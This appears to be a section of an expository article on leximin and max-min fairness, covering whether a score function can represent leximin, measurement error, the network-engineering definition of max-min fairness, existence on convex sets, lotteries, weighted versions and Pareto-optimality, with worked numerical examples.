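The same argument works for more than two people if one person has r in both allocations and everyone else has r + 1 in one and r + 2 in the other. The proof does not assume that u is continuous or has a simple formula. Each level of the worst-off position must have its own interval of scores, to leave room for differences at the next position, and the number line does not have enough non-overlapping intervals.

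The argument goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu, who used it in 1954 for the ordinary lexicographic order. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, extends it to rankings of pairs that compare one quantity first and use another to break ties. Leximin for two people compares the smallest entry first and uses the largest to break ties. Another of Banerjee's examples is a utilitarian ranking that compares pairs by their sum and breaks ties in favour of the more equal pair, which no function represents either. The difficulty therefore comes from strict priority between two quantities that vary continuously.

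Weighted sums of the sorted entries can approximate leximin. For two people, let the score be 100 times the smaller entry plus the larger one. Then (1.1, 1.1) scores 111.1 and (1, 5) scores 105, which agrees with leximin. But (1.01, 1.01) scores only 102.01, less than (1, 5), even though leximin ranks it higher. With any fixed weights, a large enough gain to the better-off person can outweigh a loss to the worse-off one, which never happens under leximin. Ogryczak and colleagues describe leximin as the limiting case of these scores when the differences between successive weights grow without bound.

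### A score for whole numbers

If all entries are whole numbers, a score does exist. Choose a number q larger than n and compute

Φ(x) = q^(−x₁) + q^(−x₂) + … + q^(−xₙ).

The allocation with the smaller Φ ranks higher. For three people and q = 4, the earlier examples give:

- (3, 5, 3): 1/64 + 1/1024 + 1/64 = 33/1024
- (4, 2, 4): 1/256 + 1/16 + 1/256 = 72/1024
- (5, 3, 2): 1/1024 + 1/64 + 1/16 = 81/1024

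This is the leximin ranking. Frank and Murota prove the general result for burdens, which they compare from the largest entry down, and reversing the signs gives the version for benefits. Their proof uses the counting test. Suppose v is the lowest value at which the counts differ, and y has more people there than x. Each extra person adds q^(−v) to Φ(y). The people above v in x have at least v + 1 each, so together they add at most n × q^(−v−1) to Φ(x), which is less than q^(−v) because q is larger than n. Φ(x) is therefore smaller than Φ(y). Frank and Murota show that q = n is also enough when there are at least two people.

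A smaller q can give the wrong order. With q = 2, Φ is 1.5 for (1, 1, 1) and about 1.004 for (0, 9, 9), so (0, 9, 9) wrongly ranks first. With q = 4, Φ is 0.75 for (1, 1, 1) and slightly more than 1 for (0, 9, 9), so (1, 1, 1) correctly ranks first.

The formula also requires a smallest step between different amounts. With q = 3, it ranks (11, 11) above (10, 50), but if all these numbers are divided by ten, it wrongly ranks (1, 5) above (1.1, 1.1). A larger q fixes this pair, and any two given vectors can be ranked correctly with a large enough q. No single q works for all real vectors, however, because two smallest entries can be arbitrarily close together.

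Even for whole numbers, the scores quickly become hard to compute accurately. With 100 people and q = 101, someone with 10 more units than another person adds about 10²⁰ times less to the sum. Standard computer arithmetic keeps roughly 16 significant digits, so it would lose that person's contribution, and allocations that leximin ranks differently could get equal scores.

### Small changes and measurement error

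Leximin can reverse its ranking of two allocations after an arbitrarily small change to one of them. For every positive whole number k, the allocation (1 + 1/k, 1 + 1/k) ranks above (1, 5) because its smallest entry is larger than 1. Examples are (2, 2), (1.1, 1.1) and (1.001, 1.001). As k increases, these allocations approach (1, 1), but (1, 1) ranks below (1, 5) because the smallest entries are equal and 5 is more than 1. Leximin is therefore discontinuous. Maximin has no such jump, because it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 5) equally.

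The jump comes from the lexicographic comparison, in which a difference at the second position counts only if the first entries are exactly equal. Sorting does not cause it. Abernethy and colleagues prove that each Tₖ is continuous, and if every entry changes by at most 0.01, so does every sorted entry.

This matters because people usually have to estimate benefits. Henzinger and colleagues compare utilities of (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01) for two groups. Leximin selects (0.01, 0.01), but if the first group's 0.01 is an overestimate and the true figure is 0, it selects (0, 1). When each estimate may be off by up to e, a gap of more than 2e between the two allocations' smallest entries guarantees that the estimated ranking is correct. With a smaller gap, the true ranking may depend on the second position or be reversed. Choosing the wrong allocation for this reason lowers the worst-off position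 by at most 2e, so the error hardly matters to someone who cares only about that position. People in higher positions bear most of the loss, and their losses have no such limit.

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a small error in estimating the lowest share raises one later position and lowers another. The example concerns prediction programs that are more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In terms of correct predictions rather than errors, suppose program A is right for shares (0.5, 0.5, 1) of three groups and program B for shares (0.498, 1, 0.5). An organisation may also choose between them at random for each case. Any use of B lowers the first group's share below 0.5, so leximin selects A alone. Now suppose the organisation mistakenly concludes that the best possible worst-off share is 0.499. It can then use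 each program half the time, which gives (0.499, 0.75, 0.75). An error of 0.001 at the lowest position has raised the second position from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowered the third from 1 to 0.75. An even smaller error has the same effect if program B's first share is correspondingly closer to 0.5.

For any one pair of programs, though, greater precision solves the problem. If the organisation's error is only 0.00001, it can use B in at most 0.5% of cases, and the highest share falls only to 0.9975. Abernethy and colleagues call a feasible set stable if, for any shortfall we choose, small enough errors in every round guarantee that no sorted entry falls below its leximin-optimal value by more than that amount. They prove that every convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, is stable. This includes the set of all mixtures of a finite number of options. Some convex sets with curved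 boundaries are not stable, and for those any nonzero error, however small, can leave a sorted entry far below its leximin-optimal value.

Stability also determines whether the whole-number formula is a good approximation for real numbers. Writing q as eᶜ turns Φ into the sum of the terms e^(−cxᵢ). Abernethy and colleagues prove that on a stable set, the allocation that minimises this sum approaches the leximin-optimal one as c grows. The smallest entry converges quickly. If m is the best possible smallest entry, the leximin-optimal allocation has a sum of at most n × e^(−cm), so the minimising allocation does too. Its smallest entry s contributes e^(−cs) to that sum, so s is at least m − (ln n)/c. For 100 people and c = 100, s is within 0.05 of m.

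Entries from the third smallest up can need a much larger c to approach their correct values. For programs A and B, the highest share should be 1, but the mixture that minimises the sum gives about 0.75 at c = 10, 0.945 at c = 100 and 0.995 at c = 1,000. Moving B's first share closer to 0.5 makes convergence even slower, and Abernethy and colleagues show that there is no limit to how slow it can be.

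An obvious remedy for measurement error is to treat small differences as ties, but this can destroy transitivity. Henzinger and colleagues construct a case with four options, which a tolerance of 0.02 turns into:

- P = (0, 0.62)
- Q = (0.01, 0.58)
- R = (0.02, 0.54)
- S = (0.03, 0.50)

The smallest entries of neighbours on this list differ by only 0.01, which is within the tolerance, so neighbours are ranked by their second entries, and P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats S. But the smallest entries of P and S differ by 0.03, which is more than the tolerance, so S beats P. Every option loses to another, so a rule that requires an unbeaten option has no solution.

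Henzinger and colleagues also propose a version that always selects something from a finite list. In each round, it keeps every option within the tolerance of the best one remaining. For the utilities (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01), a tolerance of 0.05 keeps both in the first round and selects (0, 1), which many people would prefer, in the second. Among the four options above, a tolerance of 0.02 removes P in the first round, because 0 is more than 0.02 below S's 0.03, and the second round selects Q. Without S, P would survive the first round and win the second. The choice between P and Q therefore depends on whether S is on the list, even though S is never selected. Exact leximin avoids this because it compares each pair without reference to any other option.

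## When is an allocation max-min fair, and does such an allocation always exist?

The leximin order compares allocations with one another. Network engineers usually define max-min fairness as a condition on a single allocation: nobody can get more without reducing the share of someone who already has the same amount or less. Both definitions select the same allocation when a good can be divided as finely as people like. When a good comes in whole units, leximin still selects an allocation, but there may be none that meets the engineers' condition.

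### The definition from network engineering

In their textbook *Data Networks*, Bertsekas and Gallager introduce the condition with an example about data flows, which they call sessions. Sessions 0, 1 and 2 share one link, and sessions 0 and 3 share another. Each link can carry one unit of data per second. If every session gets 1/3, the first link is full but a third of the second is idle. Session 3 can use that third and reach 2/3 without slowing the others. It can't go higher unless session 0 drops below 1/3.

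The general definition, which Radunović and Le Boudec also use, is as follows. An allocation x in the feasible set X is max-min fair if, for every y in X and every person s with yₛ > xₛ, there is a person t with

yₜ < xₜ and xₜ ≤ xₛ.

Here y is an alternative allocation and s is someone who would gain from it. The definition requires that someone else, t, would lose, and that t had no more than s to begin with. The sizes of the gain and loss don't matter.

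The allocation (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3) meets the condition. Giving session 3 more means giving less to session 0, which already has less than session 3. Sessions 0, 1 and 2 share the first link and have 1/3 each, so giving one of them more means giving at least one of the others less. The allocation (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8) also uses both links fully and is Pareto-optimal, but it isn't max-min fair, because (0.3, 0.35, 0.35, 0.7) gives session 0 more and takes only from sessions that had more than session 0's 0.2.

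The condition xₜ ≤ xₛ must include equality. If the loser had to have strictly less, (5, 5) would not be max-min fair for the two farmers with 10 units of water, because any gain for one comes from the other, who has the same amount. Le Boudec (2021), in *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, describes the loser's rate as "already smaller", but the formula that follows includes equal rates.

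Hahne's doctoral thesis, *Round Robin Scheduling for Fair Flow Control in Data Communication Networks* (1986), describes max-min fairness as making the smallest rate in the network as large as possible, then the second-smallest, and so on. The formal version selects the allocation that ranks highest in the leximin order. Hahne credits this version to Hayden. According to Hahne, Jaffe independently developed a similar one, and Gafni and Bertsekas later stated the principle more concisely.

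Bertsekas and Gallager give both descriptions and state that they are equivalent. That is true of the networks they study, but not of every feasible set.

### At most one allocation is max-min fair

Applying the definition directly means checking every person who gains in every alternative. There is a shorter test, which Sarkar and Tassiulas (2004), in *Fair Bandwidth Allocation for Multicasting in Networks with Discrete Feasible Set*, and Xia, in *Some Results on Max-min Fairness for Resource Sharing*, state in slightly different forms. To test x against a different allocation y:

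1. Ignore everyone who has the same amount in both.
2. Among the others, find the people with the smallest amount in x.
3. If at least one of these people has less in y, x passes.

An allocation is max-min fair exactly when it is feasible and passes against every other feasible allocation. For example, (8, 5, 5) passes against (8, 6, 4) because only persons 2 and 3 have different amounts, both have 5 in the first allocation, and person 3 has only 4 in the second. In such a case, Sarkar and Tassiulas call the first allocation "fairer" than the second.

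To see why the test works, let m be the amount found in step 2. If x passes, someone with m loses. Everybody who gains had at least m, so this loser had no more than any of them, as the definition requires. If x fails, all the people from step 2 gain, and any of them can serve as s. Nobody with m or less loses, because those with less than m have the same amount in both allocations. So y is a counterexample, and x isn't max-min fair.

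The test also implies that a feasible set contains at most one max-min fair allocation. Suppose x and y are different and both max-min fair. Among the people whose amounts differ, let m be the smallest amount in x and k the smallest amount in y. Since x passes the test against y, someone with m in x has less than m in y, so k is smaller than m. Since y passes against x, m is also smaller than k, which is a contradiction.

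A max-min fair allocation is also the only leximin-optimal allocation. Let x be max-min fair and y any other feasible allocation, with m and k as before, so that k is smaller than m. The counting test from the previous section ranks x above y if x has fewer people at the lowest value where their counts differ. People who get the same amount in x and y add equally to both counts. Among the others, nobody has less than k in either allocation, at least one person has exactly k in y, and nobody has k in x. The counts therefore first differ at k, where y has more people, so x ranks above y.

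So whenever a max-min fair allocation exists, anyone looking for it can look for a leximin-optimal allocation instead.

### A leximin-optimal allocation may not be max-min fair

The converse fails. Radunović and Le Boudec give two counterexamples for two people, both of them L-shaped regions.

The outer corners of the first region are (1, 3) and (3, 1), since one person can have up to 3 only if the other has no more than 1. Both corners are leximin-optimal because both sort to (1, 3), but neither is max-min fair. Moving from (1, 3) to (3, 1) raises person 1 and lowers only person 2, who had more. The reverse move rules out (3, 1) in the same way. A max-min fair allocation must be leximin-optimal, and only the two corners are, so this region has no max-min fair allocation.

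Even without a tie, a leximin-optimal allocation can fail to be max-min fair, as the second region shows. Its outer corners are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Since (3, 1) sorts to (1, 3), it ranks above (1, 2) and is the only leximin-optimal allocation. It isn't max-min fair because moving to (1, 2) raises person 2 from 1 to 2 and lowers only person 1, who had 3.

These failures occur because the definition depends on how much the loser had before the change, but not on how little they have afterwards. Suppose the only feasible allocations are (1, 3) and (3, 0). Maximin, leximin and the total all favour (1, 3). Yet (1, 3) isn't max-min fair, because person 1 would gain from a move to (3, 0) and the loser, person 2, had more than person 1, even though person 2 would end up with nothing. In this case, the absence of a max-min fair allocation is a weak reason to think that something is wrong with (1, 3).

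Radunović and Le Boudec know of no networking problem that produces their L-shaped regions. But a max-min fair allocation can also fail to exist when goods come in whole units, and Sarkar and Tassiulas studied a practical case. Broadcasters can encode a video in layers that each add detail, and a receiver gets either all of a layer or none of it. Suppose receivers of two different videos share a link with room for nine layers. The best divisions are (5, 4) and (4, 5), but neither is max-min fair, because switching to the other gives a layer to the receiver with 4 and takes one only from the receiver with 5.

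Sarkar and Tassiulas respond with a weaker condition, maximal fairness. An allocation is maximally fair if no feasible alternative is fairer by the three-step test. Both (5, 4) and (4, 5) qualify. They prefer this condition to leximin because finding a leximin-optimal allocation of layers is NP-hard, meaning that probably no efficient method works in all cases.

Maximal fairness excludes very little, however. If the only options are (1, 3) and (3, 0), neither is fairer than the other, so both are maximally fair. Maximal fairness is therefore broader than leximin-optimality, although Radunović and Le Boudec equate the two. Every leximin-optimal allocation is maximally fair, since a fairer alternative would rank above it, but (3, 0) is maximally fair without being leximin-optimal.

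Some authors call every leximin-optimal allocation max-min fair. Ogryczak and colleagues, for instance, define the "max-min fair problem" as the search for a leximin-optimal solution. Under their definition, (5, 4) and (4, 5) are both max-min fair, but under Bertsekas and Gallager's, neither is. A claim that a max-min fair allocation is unique, or always exists, may therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

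Xia argues that leximin captures everything that matters, because who has which amount shouldn't affect how fair we judge a distribution to be. Xia says the extra requirement in the engineers' definition "adds little but is only constraining". The example of (1, 3) and (3, 0) supports this view. But under the stricter definition, anyone who complains about a max-min fair allocation can be told that any improvement for them would hurt someone who has no more than they do. Leximin doesn't guarantee this answer, and at (5, 4) it isn't available to the second receiver.

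### Existence on convex sets

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Neither the L-shaped regions nor the sets of whole numbers are convex. A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. If X is non-empty, convex and compact, it has a max-min fair allocation.

The first step is to show that a leximin-optimal allocation exists, which it does if the set of feasible allocations is non-empty and compact. The smallest entry is a continuous function of the allocation, so it reaches its maximum on this set. The allocations that reach it form another non-empty compact set, on which the second-smallest entry reaches its maximum, and so on. At least one allocation remains after n rounds. Without compactness, there may be no leximin-optimal allocation. For example, if the two farmers must leave some water in the well, however little, they can improve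 on any division by leaving less, so no division is best.

Now let x be leximin-optimal, and suppose it isn't max-min fair. Then some feasible y gives a person s more than x does and takes nothing from anyone who has xₛ or less. The proof moves a small way from x towards y:

1. For a small positive number ε, let z = (1 − ε)x + εy. This point lies on the line between x and y, so it is feasible because X is convex.
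2. Everyone with xₛ or less in x has at least as much in z, and s has more.
3. People with more than xₛ may lose, but they lose only the fraction ε of what they would lose in y. If ε is smaller than (xₜ − xₛ)/(xₜ − yₜ) for every such loser t, they all stay above xₛ.
4. Among the people with xₛ or less who gain, let v be the smallest amount anyone has in x. The same number of people have each amount below v in x and z. At v, at least one person leaves and nobody arrives. By the counting test, z ranks above x.

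This contradicts the assumption that x is leximin-optimal, so x is max-min fair. Radunović and Le Boudec prove the theorem this way, as does Xia.

In the second L-shaped region, (1, 2) shows that (3, 1) is not max-min fair, but no allocation between them is feasible. If the region were convex, it would also contain the line between them. Moving a tenth of the way from (3, 1) to (1, 2) would then give (2.8, 1.1), whose smallest entry is 1.1 instead of 1, so (3, 1) would no longer be leximin-optimal. With the line added, the max-min fair allocation is (5/3, 5/3), the point on the line where both people have the same amount.

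This theorem also justifies Bertsekas and Gallager's statement that their two descriptions are equivalent. A network's capacity limits are linear inequalities, so they define a convex set, and finite capacities make that set compact. The network therefore has exactly one leximin-optimal allocation of rates, and that allocation is max-min fair. Bertsekas and Gallager prove existence for networks more directly, with a filling procedure that constructs the allocation.

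Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for a max-min fair allocation to exist. If (1, 1) and (2, 2) are the only feasible allocations, (2, 2) is max-min fair even though the set is not convex.

### Lotteries for things that people cannot divide

Suppose two people want the same indivisible item. The feasible allocations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and, if nobody gets it, (0, 0). At (1, 0), person 2 could rise from 0 to 1, and the only loser would be person 1, who has more. So (1, 0) isn't max-min fair, and by symmetry neither is (0, 1). At (0, 0), either person could gain without the other losing, so that isn't max-min fair either, and no max-min fair allocation exists.

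If a lottery gives the item to person 1 with probability p and to person 2 otherwise, their chances of getting it are (p, 1 − p). These vectors of chances form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (1/2, 1/2) is max-min fair because one person's chance can rise only if the other's equal chance falls. More generally, for any finite list of outcomes, the vectors of expected amounts that lotteries can produce form a convex and compact set, so one of them is max-min fair.

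García-Soriano and Bonchi (2018), in *Fair-by-design matching*, apply this idea to problems such as assigning applicants to jobs. An ordinary program picks one assignment, and its choice among equally good ones may depend on something as arbitrary as alphabetical order. García-Soriano and Bonchi propose drawing the assignment at random instead. They call a lottery max-min fair if nobody's chance of a job can be raised without lowering the chance of someone no better off. With one job and n suitable applicants, the max-min fair lottery gives each applicant a chance of 1/n.

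Max-min fair chances are not always equal. In one of their examples, four applicants compete for three jobs. Job 0 suits only applicant 0, and the other three applicants are suitable only for jobs 1 and 2. A lottery can give all four a chance of 2/3, but only by sometimes leaving job 0 empty while applicant 0 has no work. Always giving job 0 to applicant 0 raises that applicant's chance to 1 without lowering anyone else's. The other three share two jobs, so their chances add up to at most 2, and the max-min fair chances are (1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3).

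Several lotteries can produce these chances. One draws with equal probability from three assignments, each leaving out a different one of applicants 1, 2 and 3. Another uses four assignments with unequal probabilities. Uniqueness therefore applies to people's chances, not to the lottery. García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that a max-min fair lottery exists whenever there is a feasible solution, and that a lottery is max-min fair exactly when the chances it gives people are leximin-optimal. For assignments between two groups, such as applicants and jobs, their rule coincides with an "egalitarian solution" that the economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed earlier.

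They also compared their lottery with random priority, which considers people in a random order. In one data set, the 1% of people with the lowest chances were matched about 3% of the time under their lottery and 2% under random priority.

Equal chances can still lead to unequal results, as in the earlier choice between two committees, and how much this matters depends on the good. Sarkar and Tassiulas report a similar proposal for layered video, in which Rubenstein and colleagues suggested adding and dropping each receiver's top layer at random so that long-run average rates come close to the max-min fair ones. With room for nine layers, two receivers would then average about 4.5 each. Sarkar and Tassiulas object that the picture quality would keep changing, which viewers may find worse than never having the fifth layer. The average rate is then a poor measure of what viewers receive, and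 dividing it fairly does not necessarily divide picture quality fairly.

### Weights and utilities

Sometimes people have unequal claims. Suppose four people live on the first farm and one on the second, and the well yields 10 units of water. An equal division between the farms gives the first farm's residents 1.25 units each and the second farm's resident 5.

Weighted max-min fairness assigns each participant i a positive weight wᵢ and compares xᵢ/wᵢ instead of xᵢ. An allocation x is weighted max-min fair if raising any xₛ requires lowering some xₜ with

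xₜ/wₜ ≤ xₛ/wₛ.

With weights of 4 and 1, the farms get (8, 2), or 2 units per resident. If the first farm's pump can deliver only 6 units, the shares no longer match the four-to-one ratio of the weights. The result is (6, 4), because limiting the second farm to 1.5 units would waste water without helping the first.

Utility-based max-min fairness replaces the weights with strictly increasing functions φᵢ, which convert amounts into utilities. Raising any xₛ must require lowering some xₜ with φₜ(xₜ) ≤ φₛ(xₛ). The weighted version is the special case φᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ/wᵢ. Radunović and Le Boudec point out that, in both versions, x meets the condition exactly when the converted vector is max-min fair in the ordinary sense on the set of converted vectors. The proof of uniqueness therefore applies to both versions unchanged.

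Bertsekas and Gallager use such functions to express priorities that vary with the amount of traffic, which fixed weights can't do. For example, let two sessions share one link, with φ₁(x₁) = √x₁ and φ₂(x₂) = x₂. The fair allocation is (1, 1) if the link's capacity is 2, (4, 2) if it is 6 and (9, 3) if it is 12. As capacity grows from 2 to 12, session 1 goes from getting the same rate as session 2 to getting three times as much.

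If everyone has the same strictly increasing utility function, converting amounts to utilities doesn't change which allocation is max-min fair, because the function preserves the order of any two amounts and the definition depends only on that order. Radunović and Le Boudec give an example in which two flows can have at most 7 and 3 units and at most 8 together. The max-min fair rates are (5, 3). If both flows have the utility function x², the max-min fair utilities are (25, 9), which correspond to the same rates.

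The set of feasible utilities in this example isn't convex. The rates (5, 3) and (7, 1) give utilities of (25, 9) and (49, 1). Their midpoint is (37, 5), which would require rates of about 6.08 and 2.24, and these add up to more than 8. The existence theorem for convex sets therefore doesn't apply directly. Radunović and Le Boudec prove that a fair allocation still exists if the set of amounts is convex and compact and every utility function is continuous and increasing. They take the small step from x towards y in amounts and then convert the result into utilities. Since the functions are increasing and continuous, the step gives a small gain to everyone who is better off in y and only a small loss to anyone who is worse off.

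Continuity matters because some services are nearly useless below a certain rate. In *Fair Allocation of Utilities in Multirate Multicast Networks*, Sarkar and Tassiulas (2002) consider utility functions that may have jumps or flat stretches. A single jump can rule out a fair allocation. Suppose a video call with rate x₁ and a file transfer with rate x₂ share 10 megabits per second. The call's utility is x₁ below 6 megabits per second and x₁ + 10 from 6 upwards, and the transfer's utility is x₂ + 3.

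The only leximin-optimal allocation is (6, 4), with utilities of 16 and 7. Giving the call even slightly less than 6 would drop its utility from 16 to below 6, and giving it more would push the transfer's utility below 7. But moving to (5.9, 4.1) raises the transfer's utility from 7 to 7.1 and lowers only the call's, which was 16. So (6, 4) isn't max-min fair, and no other allocation can be.

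## Why is a max-min fair allocation Pareto-optimal?

Maximin may select (3, 3, 3) when (3, 4, 5) is feasible, but a max-min fair allocation is never Pareto-dominated in this way. The shortest proof follows directly from the definition. A second proof uses sorted vectors and also covers leximin-optimal allocations that are not max-min fair.

An allocation dominates another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. A feasible allocation is Pareto-optimal if no feasible allocation dominates it.

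### The proof from the definition

Let x be max-min fair, and suppose that a feasible allocation y dominates it. Then some person s has more in y than in x. By the definition of max-min fairness, there must be a person t who has less in y than in x, and who has no more than s in x. But nobody has less in y than in x, because y dominates x, so t does not exist. Therefore no feasible allocation dominates x.

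The proof relies only on the fact that somebody has to lose, regardless of how much t had. This also holds for the weighted and utility-based versions, so the proof covers them too.

### The proof from sorted vectors

The divisions of video layers in the previous section, (5, 4) and (4, 5), are leximin-optimal but not max-min fair, so the proof above doesn't apply to them. To cover such cases, we need to show that an allocation that dominates another also ranks above it in the leximin order.

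Suppose y dominates x.

1. Choose a position k. In x, the people at position k and above all have at least Tₖ(x), the k-th smallest entry. There are n − k + 1 of them.
2. None of them has less in y, so they all still have at least Tₖ(x).
3. At most k − 1 people can therefore have less than Tₖ(x) in y. So the k-th smallest entry of y is at least Tₖ(x).
4. This holds for every k, so no sorted entry is smaller in y than in x. The total is larger in y, and sorting does not change totals, so at least one sorted entry must be larger.
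5. At the first position where the sorted vectors differ, y has the larger entry. So y ranks above x.

For example, let x = (6, 2, 5) and y = (6, 7, 5). Only person 2 gains, moving from the lowest position to the highest, but every entry of the sorted vector increases, from (2, 5, 6) to (5, 6, 7). For k = 2, in step 1 we select persons 1 and 3, who have 6 and 5 in x. Both still have at least 5 in y, so at most one person can have less than 5 there, and the second-smallest entry is at least 5.

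No feasible allocation ranks above a leximin-optimal allocation, so none dominates it. Every max-min fair allocation is leximin-optimal, and Radunović and Le Boudec conclude from this that every max-min fair allocation is also Pareto-optimal.

The sorting argument also rules out some Pareto-optimal allocations. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, discuss a comparison in which one allocation is at least as good as another if, after some rearrangement of people's places, everyone has at least as much. With only one good, this is the same as comparing the sorted vectors entry by entry. Suppose the only feasible allocations are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Both are Pareto-optimal, because each is better for one person. But swapping the two people in (3, 1) gives (1, 3), which dominates (1, 2). Leximin therefore rejects (1, 2), even though (1, 3) is not feasible.

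### What maximin guarantees

Maximin guarantees only that no feasible alternative is better for everyone. Suppose x maximises the smallest entry and a feasible y gives everyone more. Let j be the person with the least in y. Person j has more in y than in x, and j's entry in x is at least the smallest entry of x. So the smallest entry of y is larger than that of x, which contradicts the assumption that x maximises the smallest entry.

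This argument fails if one person's amount stays the same. For example, the two flows from the previous section can have at most 7 and 3 units, and at most 8 together. The smallest entry cannot exceed 3, so every allocation (x₁, 3) with x₁ between 3 and 5 solves the maximin problem. At (3, 3), no change can increase both flows, because the second is already at its limit. But (5, 3) increases the first flow by two units without reducing the second, so (3, 3) is not Pareto-optimal.

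If maximin has only one solution, that solution is Pareto-optimal. Suppose x is the only solution and a feasible y dominates it. Since nobody has less in y, the smallest entry of y is at least as large as that of x. Then y also solves the maximin problem, so x was not the only solution.

When maximin has several solutions, at least one is Pareto-optimal if a leximin-optimal allocation exists, because that allocation is one of the solutions. But Ogryczak and colleagues warn that large practical problems usually have several solutions, and that standard software returns one of them essentially at random. In their example, a planner is choosing sites for a service, and one client lives far from every possible site. Maximin then minimises that client's distance and ignores everyone else's. *Pessimistic Evaluation* reports a similar problem in a 2021 comparison of search systems, where 83% of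 the entries tied when judged by their worst result. Most systems fail completely on at least one query, so their lowest score is zero however well they do on the rest.

Choosing a maximin solution with the largest total also avoids the waste that leximin avoids. Such an allocation is Pareto-optimal because any allocation that dominated it would also be a maximin solution and would have a larger total. In the earlier example with five allocations, this tie-break would accept both (4, 9, 6) and (10, 5, 4), which each total 19, while leximin selects only (4, 9, 6). Pareto-optimality is therefore a reason to add a tie-break to maximin, but it does not determine which one to use.

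Maximin needs no supplement when a Pareto-optimal allocation gives everyone the same amount. Ogryczak and colleagues prove that such an allocation is the only maximin solution. Any maximin solution must give everyone at least that amount, and if it gave anyone more, it would dominate the equal allocation.

Equality alone doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018) has an example where another bargaining rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives three people utilities of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) although a feasible alternative dominates this result. That rule gives everyone the same fraction of the highest utility they could get, so it stops when one person's utility can't rise any further, while leximin continues to raise the others' utilities.

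### Pareto-optimal allocations that are not max-min fair

A Pareto-optimal allocation isn't always max-min fair. With the same limits of 7, 3 and 8, the allocation (7, 1) is Pareto-optimal because the first flow is at its limit and the second can increase only if the first decreases. But (7, 1) isn't max-min fair, because moving to (6, 2) raises the flow that had 1 and lowers only the flow that had 7.

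The Pareto-optimal allocations in this example are (5, 3), (7, 1) and every allocation on the line between them. Only (5, 3) is max-min fair. All of them total 8, so maximising the total does not single out (5, 3) either.

### Pareto-optimal among which alternatives?

An allocation can be Pareto-optimal in one feasible set but not in a larger one. Radunović and Le Boudec describe a network in which two senders transmit to the same destination. Both can use a shared link, and the first sender also has a direct link. Each link carries one unit. If the first sender may use only the shared link, the max-min fair rates are (0.5, 0.5), and neither sender can gain unless the other loses. If the first sender may also use the direct link, the max-min fair rates are (1, 1), which is better for both. The proof shows that (0.5, 0.5) is Pareto-optimal under the restriction to the shared link, but it does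 not justify the restriction.

The result also depends on whose amounts we compare. If an engineer treats the three routes as separate claimants, with both links open, the max-min fair rates are 1 for the direct route and 0.5 for each of the two routes through the shared link. The first sender, which has two routes, gets 1.5 in total, while the second gets 0.5. These rates are still Pareto-optimal for the senders, but they are max-min fair only for the routes.

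### Amounts and preferences

An allocation can be Pareto-optimal in the amounts people receive but not in their utilities. Suppose Ann and Ben share 10 apples and 10 pears, and each gets 5 of both. This division is max-min fair for each fruit. If an apple is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and a pear is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben, each has a utility of 15. But if Ann trades all her pears for all Ben's apples, each has a utility of 20.

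Radford (1945) describes a real case in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*. The prisoners at first received equal, regular rations and Red Cross parcels, but they soon began to trade. A non-smoker, for instance, would give a smoker his cigarettes in exchange for chocolate, which made both better off than they had been with equal parcels.

Dividing goods equally and then letting people trade works for Ann and Ben, but it doesn't give us a consistent way to rank all allocations. Fleurbaey and Trannoy consider transfers from someone who has at least as much of every good as the receiver, and more of at least one. After the transfer, the giver must still have at least as much of every good as the receiver. They show that counting every such transfer as an improvement conflicts with the Pareto principle once people's preferences differ even slightly.

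Ann and Ben's preferences are enough to produce the conflict:

| Allocation | Ann's apples and pears | Ben's apples and pears | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Q | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| R | 5 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 10 | 13 |
| S | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 12 | 9 |

Going from P to Q, Ann gives Ben two apples and their shares become equal, so Q ranks above P. Both prefer R to Q, so R ranks above Q. Going from R to S, Ben gives Ann two pears and their shares become equal again, so S ranks above R. But both prefer P to S, so P must also rank above S, and no transitive ranking can respect both principles. The total supplies of fruit differ between Q and R, so the example applies to a ranking that covers more than one possible supply.

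Max-min fairness avoids the conflict if it compares a single number for each person and that number reflects the person's preferences. The proofs then rule out any change that would raise someone's number without lowering another's. But this requires a scale on which Ann's position can be compared with Ben's. Rawls's index of primary goods is one such scale, but Allan Gibbard objects in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing it. Even with a definite index, an allocation that is Pareto-optimal in index values may still allow trades that both people want, because the index may weigh goods differently than they do.

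Risk raises the same issue. Suppose two people can have 1 unit each, or toss a coin for 5 units, with nothing for the loser. If they care only about expected amounts, both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 2.5 units. Leximin selects (1, 1) if it compares final amounts, because the toss always leaves someone with nothing, but it selects the toss if it compares expected amounts. A rule that is Pareto-optimal for final amounts can therefore reject a gamble that everyone prefers. In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah use a lottery version of leximin to divide unused classrooms among charter schools in California, and prove that this version is Pareto-optimal.

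### Approximate solutions

Leximin-optimal allocations are sometimes too hard to compute exactly, and an approximate one may not be Pareto-optimal. Hartman and colleagues call an allocation a 0.9-approximation if it ranks at least as high as every feasible allocation would after losing 10% of each entry. In one of their examples, the feasible sorted vectors are (10, 10, 100), (9, 9, 90), (9, 50, 50) and (8, 1000, 1000). The second is a 0.9-approximation because it equals 90% of the first. If each person has the same position in both, everyone would be better off with the first.

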